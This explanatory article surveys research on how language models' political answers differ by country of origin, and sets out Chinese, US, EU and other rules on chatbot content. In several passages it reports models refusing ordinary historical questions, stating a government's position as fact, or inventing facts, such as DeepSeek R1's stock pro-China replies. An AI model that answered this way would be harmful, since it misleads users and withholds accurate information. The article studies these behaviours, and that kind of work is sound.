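# How the values and political stances of AI language models differ by country of origin

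## What is compared when researchers compare models from different countries?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Companies in many countries now build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek in China; Mistral in France; Yandex and Sberbank in Russia; and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

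Models from different countries sometimes give very different answers to the same political question. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, and it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". It declined to answer a question about the significance of Tiananmen Square. Researchers have tried to measure such differences over thousands of questions, but their results depend a good deal on which version of a model they test, what they count, and who or what scores the answers.

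### From training text to answer

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next word fragment across a huge collection of documents, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve the predictions. This makes the model likely to continue text with views that are common in the documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of three openly documented model families. Every collection had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and across eight policy issues, the correlation between stances in the text and in the models' answers was 0.88.

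A correlation over eight issues cannot show that the text caused the answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal effect by further pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web text. All three sets made the model's answers about China's government more favourable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After only 6,400 examples, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Ordinary training collections already contain such material. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection, 1.64% of documents overlapped heavily with state-coordinated media (news text that a government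 scripts or curates), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample questions with good answers, followed by preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers marked better and worse. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked small Llama and Qwen models through both steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers early and strongly, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, barely changed that probability and instead raised support for immigration. Preference training mostly changed little, because the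 better and worse answers in the usual data express nearly the same values, but one of the three methods tested raised support on climate change by 0.27.

Researchers have not settled how much of a model's values comes from each stage of training. Ceron and colleagues found that, in most of their models, answers already matched the training text before any post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports similar evidence from reward models, which score answers during preference training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, and the underlying pretrained models differed in the same way. However, the values of models that have only been pretrained are hard to measure with surveys. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), such models picked the first option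 listed for at least 94.9% of questions, so those answers don't reveal their values. The evidence is consistent with pretraining giving a model an initial leaning that the first round of fine-tuning can shift quickly. Most of it comes from small open models, because commercial developers rarely publish their data.

The developer can also steer a finished model without retraining it by changing its system prompt, the written instructions that the software places before each conversation. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes a system prompt for xAI's Grok that permits the model to disregard a user's demand for a partisan reply and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

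The outermost layer consists of filters, separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) reports that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Removing the filters does not leave a neutral model. Lin argues that pretraining has already passed on the norms and omissions of its documents, and that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

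### Access paths

System prompts and filters are separate from a model's weights, so its answers depend on how a person reaches it. The main ways to reach a model are the consumer app, the developer interface (through which other software sends questions), a third-party host, and a local copy. Only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, can be used as a local copy.

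*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers and seven hosting services. Seven of the developers ran both a chatbot and a developer interface, and none of these disclosed which dated version of the model served the chatbot. The chatbot and the interface can differ in version, system prompt or filter without public notice. Microsoft's Azure service offers the same OpenAI models as OpenAI's own interface, but by default it applies a content filter that OpenAI's interface lacks. Hosts may also store the weights at different numerical precision, which can affect the output. The model behind a fixed name can also change, and "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

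*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, accessed through a cloud service, returned a technical error on sensitive prompts, probably because a filter stopped them before they reached the model. A study that records this error as a refusal measures the service rather than the model, and someone running a related open model on their own computer might get a different result. R1, by contrast, kept its restrictions when Naseh and colleagues ran it locally. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the weights applies to every copy of the model, while one in the provider's service applies only to that service.

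### Values, stances and developer origin

"Value" and "stance" here describe regularities in a model's answers and don't imply that the model believes anything. Bhatia and colleagues define a stance as the position an answer takes on one question (support, neutral or oppose) and a value as the average of those stances over many questions on a topic. For each topic, they asked 50 questions, collected five answers to each, and averaged the probabilities of the three labels. A model's value on immigration might be 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to every policy statement, varying the wording and sometimes reversing the meaning. A model scores near +1 or −1 if its answers consistently take the same side and near 0 if they are divided. They prefer "stance" to "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as something that needs correcting.

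This repetition is necessary because a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on fourteen topics, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. About 88% of the variation was among differently worded prompts given to the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. A single striking reply, such as one shared in a screenshot, is therefore weak evidence about a model.

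A model's developer origin is the country where the organisation that trained it is based. Models with different developer origins can differ for several reasons. The law may require certain answers, as China's content rules do. Developers in different countries also train on different text, support different languages and sell to different customers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English and so may reflect Russian texts more strongly than Anthropic's Claude, which supports all six official UN languages. Any of these factors could cause a gap between Russian and American models, and comparing averages cannot separate their effects.

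Companies within one country also make different choices. Amayuelas and colleagues measured how often each model gave equal help to requests to argue for and against the same thing. The four American models ranged from 81.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 99.6% (Gemini 3 Flash), and the two Chinese models scored 78.2% and 84.8%. With so few models, a national average depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. Liu and colleagues found that the overall gap in refusals between countries changed with the set of models.

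To address this, they asked the same model for help with the same political activity, set in China, in a foreign country or in an invented place. If the model refuses more often only when the setting is China, general caution cannot explain the difference. The design still does not show whether law, training data or company policy caused the pattern. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) use "censorship" only for restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under compulsion, and a count of refusals alone cannot establish that compulsion.

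### The main measures

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of questions a model declines to answer. Refusals can be hard to count because they take different forms. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* describes some that were short and unexplained and others that cited law, company policy or safety. The refusal rate also misses slanted answers. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts on which R1 showed censorship. The model refused 2.7% of them and gave a stock reply favourable to China to the other 97.3%. The researchers chose prompts that triggered this behaviour, so these percentages do not describe R1's answers in general.

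Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing a model's answers with facts that anyone can check. A model can fail by rejecting a true premise, leaving out the central fact or making up a fact. Accuracy can be measured for a question like "What is the current immigration rate?" but not for whether a country should admit fewer immigrants.

Endorsement means that a reply states a government's official position as fact. US officials measured both endorsement and refusal when they tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. They scored whether each model engaged with a question and how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points, according to a memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

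Favourability is how positively an answer portrays its subject. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without hinting that the answers would be graded. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the same model and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the text portrayed the person. Waight and colleagues instead compared answers in pairs, asking which of the two portrayed a country, leader or institution more favourably. Pairs are easier to judge than single answers, but they measure the difference between two answers and can hide how favourable both are. In *Model Audit*, their later test of newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were judged more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already strongly pro-China.

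Some researchers compare models with human survey answers to see which populations the models resemble. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the lean of neutral passages in each language with the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and family. They found no reliable match on any of eleven topics, though with only sixteen languages the test could have missed a real one. Survey questions also have drawbacks, because models are sensitive to the exact wording and the order of the options, and people seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Buyl and colleagues therefore used open descriptions instead.

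### How the treatment of refusals changes a score

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about China. The model refuses 40, endorses the official line in 36 and criticises it in 24. The researcher wants a single number from −1 (always critical) to +1 (always in line), like the "pro-China lean" that Ozerov (2026) computes for the testing company Vals AI in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*. An endorsement counts as +1 and a criticism as −1, but the researcher must also decide how to score the refusals.

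If a refusal counts as zero, the lean is (36 − 24) / 100 = 0.12. If it counts as +1, the lean is (36 + 40 − 24) / 100 = 0.52. If the researcher leaves refusals out, only 60 answers remain and the lean is (36 − 24) / 60 = 0.20. The table adds a second model that never refuses, endorses the official line 58 times and criticises it 42 times.

| Rule for refusals | First model (40 refusals) | Second model (no refusals) |
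|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Count as +1 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Leave out | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Under the first rule the second model looks more pro-China, and under the other two the first one does. Not one answer has changed.

Scoring a refusal as zero makes sense if a model that declines has taken no side. Scoring it as +1 makes sense where the government wants silence, as with Tiananmen, but it assumes that every refusal serves the government. Liu and colleagues found Chinese models refusing to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. If refusals are left out, the score reflects only what the model wrote. A model that refuses the most sensitive questions is then scored only on the milder ones.

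In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, and the researchers excluded these refusals. Their earlier method kept refusals, which typically lost to the fuller answers they were compared with. The wording of the prompts also affects how often models refuse. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which also leaves refusals out of its averages, reports a refusal rate of 5% for prompts built from fixed templates and 2% for prompts written by a language model. The safest practice is to publish the refusal rate next to the lean, and to show the lean under more than one rule for handling refusals.

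### Model judges and the meaning of "balanced"

A study with tens of thousands of answers is too large for people to grade by hand, so researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. In a study by Amayuelas and colleagues, three model judges graded the same pairs of for-and-against answers, and the share they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did, and it appeared to apply the refusal scale in reverse. All three agreed on which topics showed the most imbalance and in which direction, so such patterns are more reliable than the absolute level of even-handedness.

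Newer judges still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts when irrelevant cues changed. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, slightly more than the 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

A judge can also have its own political lean. Khetan and Khetan asked three judges to score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a deliberately balanced answer from −100 (left) to +100 (right). The balanced answer averaged +15.5. The judges agreed closely, so adding more of them would not have exposed the shift. The researchers could detect it only because they had included an answer they believed should score near 0. This evidence rests on one control answer, which the researchers themselves judged to be balanced.

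Some studies check for national leanings directly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models treat two countries in matching conflicts. The study used a judge model from a developer whose models it did not test. It then rescored everything with a second judge, hid the countries' names, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The ranking of models held up under the second judge, and hiding the names made little difference.

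Such checks cannot settle what "balanced" should mean. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean openly includes answers that describe the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so a score of zero marks the midpoint of one political outlook. A forum post, *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, has a cruder version of this problem. Its prompt tells the judge that it is a researcher "looking for Bias in Chinese LLMs", even when the judge is scoring American and French models. This gives the judge little reason to notice an American slant.

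Some studies compare models without choosing a midpoint. Buyl and colleagues do not assume that a neutral position exists, and report only how models differ from one another. Amayuelas and colleagues measure each model against two opposing cases that the model itself wrote. *Poli-Bias* tests whether a model treats two countries alike when their roles are the same. These designs can show that models differ or that one is inconsistent, but determining which of two differing models is closer to the truth about Tiananmen requires a test of accuracy.

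## What do governments require models to say or avoid?

Models from different countries may answer differently partly because of the law. China requires public chatbots to uphold official values, and its regulators test many of them before launch. The US federal government sets conditions on the political slant of models its agencies buy. Russia, India and the Gulf states have broad speech and cybercrime laws that can apply to a chatbot's answers, though legislators wrote most of them with human speakers in mind.

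### China's Interim Measures and standards

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect that August. Article 2 limits the measures to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

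Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Its bans include content that incites separatism or harms the national image. It also calls on providers to make answers more accurate, but doesn't address cases where an accurate answer would harm the national image. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means public chatbots in general.

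Two technical documents set out tests for these duties. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and has the same main thresholds. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose services the national standard covers, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry.

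Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, in wording close to Article 4, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen concern business misconduct, individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Neither document mentions the Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status, or supplies sample answers, so developers have to work out for themselves what "harming the national image" covers.

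### How a developer tests a model

The process starts with the training text. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer checks a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the text, the developer checks it again and filters all of it. At least 96% of 4,000 randomly chosen items must then pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a sample covering a tenth of the data must pass an automated check. Foreign text is allowed in a "reasonable" combination with domestic text. TC260's version also excluded any information that China's internet controls block, but the national standard's rules on sources don't include that clause.

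The choice of training text can shift a model's answers, so these filters could affect them even if nobody tested the finished model. It is less clear how closely companies follow the filtering rules. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators would struggle to enforce the rules on tracing training data, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal data that breaks the rules.

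Next, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. It updates them monthly. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software grades at least 1,000. In both cases, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. The test applies to the model's direct output, so a developer cannot reach the pass mark by adding a filter, although filters can catch some of the remaining bad answers later.

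By that definition, a model that refused every question would score 100%. Two other tests rule this out. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tries at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions tried from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot cannot meet the standard by refusing all questions about Chinese politics. It has to give answers that avoid the listed risks. These might be dry descriptions or official positions stated as fact.

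The rule is different for models built for one field. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the questions the chatbot should answer, but must then add it to the questions it should refuse. A refusal from such a model might reflect its narrow purpose more than the sensitivity of the question.

Developers also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Developers can use it to screen training text, users' questions and the model's answers. Providers must also suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. TC260 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the national standard lets each provider choose and announce its own.

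The standard that sets these numbers is a recommendation, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates. Its main text contains the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on prohibited content in a data source, while the size of the question sets, the keyword library and the refusal limits are in an appendix "for reference". But regulators often ask for more than the standard does. According to Bit Wise, the technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on the questions a model should refuse.

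Chinese developers also publish scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two academic tests that include questions on Party ideology. One answer key gives "Central Government authorization" as the only source of Hong Kong's autonomy. These tests are separate from the official ones. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, notes that university researchers appear to have created them and that no law requires them. ChatGPT outscored a model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu on C-Eval's ideology questions, which suggests that a high score reflects knowledge of the official answer rather than a tendency to volunteer it.

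### Filing and enforcement

Officials test a public chatbot themselves before it can launch, whatever the developer's own results. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the process, based on interviews Bit Wise conducted from April to June 2024 with lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then files its test questions, blocked keywords and annotation rules, and gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for trying the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC does not publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected politically sensitive content to be central.

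Scholars disagree about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators treat registration like a licence, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots in 2024. The interviewees also said that the procedure kept changing and differed between companies. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) also describes a system that controls what goes into a model and checks the result before release.

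The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Many services are accepted, but the CAC publishes only successes, so these figures don't show how many companies gave up or how much companies changed their models before being accepted.

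In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first target was products that had skipped filing or registration, according to the National Law Review. In June, authorities in Guangdong summoned six developers for offering services before completing the required procedures (MLex, *Guangdong AI developers summoned amid China's nationwide crackdown on AI misuse*, 2025). *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts by 20 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* makes the stronger claim that the products were "removed".

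Little of the campaign concerned chatbots' political answers. The examples companies published were mostly deepfakes, unlabelled videos and apps that "undress" people in photographs, though the China Media Project found that Tencent had apparently also removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT from China. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the CAC enforces registration, but only weak evidence of how it polices what registered models say.

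In April 2026 the CAC penalised three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-generated content, citing breaches of the Interim Measures and other rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that a four-month campaign beginning on 30 April covered the registration of large models, their safety reviews and their training data. How strictly officials enforce the rules may depend on the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that since 2017 China's leaders have tightened ideological control over AI when they felt strong and loosened it when they needed growth.

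The government also plans to extend the values requirement to all internet information services. Article 3 of a draft regulation in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) would make the core socialist values a guiding principle for them. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a new section on services that use AI would require labels on generated content and forbid using algorithms to disrupt online opinion. Public comment closed on 2 August 2026.

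### Do the Chinese rules reach published weights?

The Interim Measures regulate services to the public in mainland China, and a company that offers a model to that public needs a filing. Under Article 2, a Chinese company that only publishes the same model's weights for people abroad to download does not appear to need one, and neither does an American company that hosts those weights for American users.

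The rules can still affect users abroad indirectly. Because the 90% test applies to direct output, developers have a reason to train acceptable answers into the weights, and keeping a second version without that training would take extra work. But the Measures don't require the published version to match the domestic one. In early 2024, Yu, in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, put seven political statements and four open questions to Chinese models. DeepSeek's answers followed official positions both on its own website and on Hugging Face, a foreign site for sharing models. Alibaba's and Baichuan's answers sometimes differed between the two sites, and a model from 01.AI seemed uncensored on Hugging Face. The test was small and the models are old, but the differences are consistent with developers being free to decide how the published version answers.

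For models that run on a phone or another device, the national standard requires a keyword filter, safety logs and regular updates. Someone abroad who downloads only the model's weights gets none of these.

TC260 required services built on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still use such a model if it fine-tuned it enough and passed the tests. The national standard no longer contains the clause.

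### The United States and the European Union

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, with attention to historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a "dogma" to keep out. It does not regulate what companies offer to the public.

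The White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Unlike China's rules, the memorandum sets no test questions or pass marks. Under the executive order behind it, vendors can show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts or specifications, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay to have its model removed. Because these conditions come from an executive order, not a statute, a president can withdraw them without Congress.

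The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not prescribe or ban political opinions in a model's answers. It bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. A general chatbot is not classed as high-risk merely because it can discuss an election. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which in the Act's explanatory text include harm to democratic processes. Each company decides how to reduce those risks, which could include changing how its model discusses an election.

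EU member states also have their own speech laws. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Holocaust-denying statements by xAI's Grok to an existing investigation of the platform X.

### Russia, India and the Gulf states

Since March 2022, Russia's criminal code has punished "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. Other provisions penalise "discrediting" the army, calling for violations of Russia's territorial integrity, and denying the findings of the Nuremberg tribunal. In December 2022, Russia extended its ban on "propaganda" for non-traditional sexual relations to all ages. These laws set no test for language models, but a Russian company whose chatbot contradicts the defence ministry about the war in Ukraine could face legal risk, and the simplest way to reduce that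 risk is to make the chatbot avoid the subject.

India's Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, as later amended, sets a prison term of up to six months for publishing a map of India that differs from the official Survey of India maps, and up to three years for questioning the country's frontiers in a way likely to harm its security. A model that draws or describes the border in Kashmir could raise issues under both provisions.

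India also came close to requiring approval before release. In February 2024 a minister said that an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist broke Indian law. On 1 March the technology ministry told companies to get permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to the public. Two weeks later it replaced this advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking companies to warn users instead.

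In the United Arab Emirates, a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime imposes at least a year in prison and a fine for using the internet to spread false news or claims that contradict official announcements. It also punishes mocking the state. Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Both laws are broad enough to cover text that a company's chatbot produces, but neither was designed to settle whether the developer, the host or the user is responsible for that text.

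### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Main examples | When the state can act | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | China | Before launch and in later inspections | Developers that do not serve the mainland public |
| Purchasing conditions | US federal agencies | When signing or ending a contract | Companies that do not sell to those agencies |
| Liability after the fact | Russia, India, Gulf states, EU members | After a statement appears | Companies beyond the reach of the courts |
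| Ownership or funding | Russia, Gulf states | Throughout development | Developers without state owners or money |

Ownership is the hardest of these to study, because an owner can influence a model without publishing a rule. The Russian state holds a majority of Sberbank, an Abu Dhabi government research centre develops the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain. These ties do not prove that officials choose a model's answers. Governments also fund models for other reasons, such as supporting local industry or languages that foreign developers neglect.

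Some of these facts support the view that all states shape models and that China is only more explicit about it. The US order is presented as a demand for neutrality, but a government still decides which ideas count as dogma. A company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a special version. India prescribes a map, and Germany forbids certain claims about history. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) attributes the efforts of China, the EU and the United States to shared concerns about the social, economic and geopolitical effects of AI. Vague rules against "ideological dogmas" or "harming the national image" can also make companies cautious in any country.

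China's rules arguably differ in kind from other countries', partly because officials can test a chatbot and block its release before it has broken any law. The rules also cover more of a model's development, including the choice of training text and the questions it must refuse. And they protect the political system from criticism, whereas a ban on Holocaust denial leaves people free to criticize the government that enforces it.

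Whether a government tests models before launch matters less than whether people in the country can lawfully use another model that gives the forbidden answer. Even without such a test, the threat of a long prison sentence could lead a Russian developer to censor its chatbot. An American who dislikes the version sold to federal agencies can use a different one, and a company can refuse the government's terms and still sell to the public. In mainland China, every public chatbot falls under the same values requirement, and ChatGPT is not available as an alternative. By this measure, the Chinese system differs in kind from American purchasing rules and the EU's AI Act. It differs less from the systems in Russia and the Gulf states, and the difference depends more on how their authorities use broad laws than on what those laws contain.

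## How do Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics?

China's rules require developers to protect the national image, but don't specify whether a chatbot should refuse a question about the Tiananmen protests or answer it in official terms. The Chinese models that researchers tested in 2023 often refused such questions. Most newer models answer them, and many of their answers state the government's position as fact. Estimates of how common this is range from a few percent of answers to more than 80%, mostly because researchers have asked different questions and counted different things.

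### Refusals and false answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and a DeepSeek model. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The DeepSeek model and GPT-4o date from 2025 and the rest from 2023, so the study mainly describes the first generation of Chinese chatbots.

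The questions were based on events that the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The researchers asked each model every question once in each of 100 separate conversations, in random order, although they could not complete all 100 with Ernie Bot. They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". These classifications matched those of human and model judges more than 90% of the time. The list of phrases also included "I do not know", so the count may include some replies where the model lacked the answer.

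When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which lacked the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6 to 10% for the OpenAI models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than the OpenAI models, though BaiChuan refused so many questions that it had fewer chances to be wrong. The grading method agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

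The inaccurate answers took three forms. In some, the model disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In others, the model left out the central fact. One reply about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". In the third form, the model invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as "a Japanese scientist" known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Models also invent facts when their training data contains little text on a subject, so the Liu answer alone does not prove censorship.

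Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or more cautious in general. They looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive topics such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. They left out dissidents and acts of repression, and confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each topic. The Chinese models refused much less often on these questions than on the full set, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. General weakness or caution should have raised refusals on both sets.

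This test does less to rule out training data as an explanation. Baidu covers the topics the researchers chose, so Chinese training text probably does too. But decades of censorship have removed much of what people wrote about protests from the Chinese internet, so a model may know least about the topics in the sensitive set. To address this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English, where gaps in Chinese text should matter less. The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

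The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three later Chinese models. This timing also suggests that regulation contributed to the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They consider regulation a likely contributor because the other explanations cannot account for the whole gap.

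All of these figures come from developer interfaces, and ordinary users may see more censorship. When the researchers tried the models by hand, Ernie Bot responded to some prompts by telling the user to change the subject, then erased the conversation. Nonpolitical questions can also trigger refusals. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

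### From refusal to endorsement

Pan and Xu distinguish topics that the Chinese government suppresses completely, such as protests and dissidents, from topics on which it censors only certain viewpoints, such as Taiwan and ethnic minorities. The government prefers silence about the Tiananmen protests of 1989, so it benefits when a model refuses to discuss them. It promotes its own account of Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, and a model can repeat that account. The Hong Kong protests of 2019 partly fit both categories, because they were a mass movement against the authorities but Beijing has also publicised its version of them. A test with many questions about Tiananmen will therefore tend to find refusals, while one with many questions about Xinjiang will tend to find endorsements of the government's account, which helps to explain why test sets usually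 mix several subjects.

The way DeepSeek's models censor their answers has changed over time. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared successive models on sensitive questions. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time in December 2024, and the original R1 did so only 30% of the time a month later. R1 still tended to explore a question in a long list of points, sometimes including China's view. Its update, R1-0528, more often gave short template replies that evaded the question and read like statements by Party representatives.

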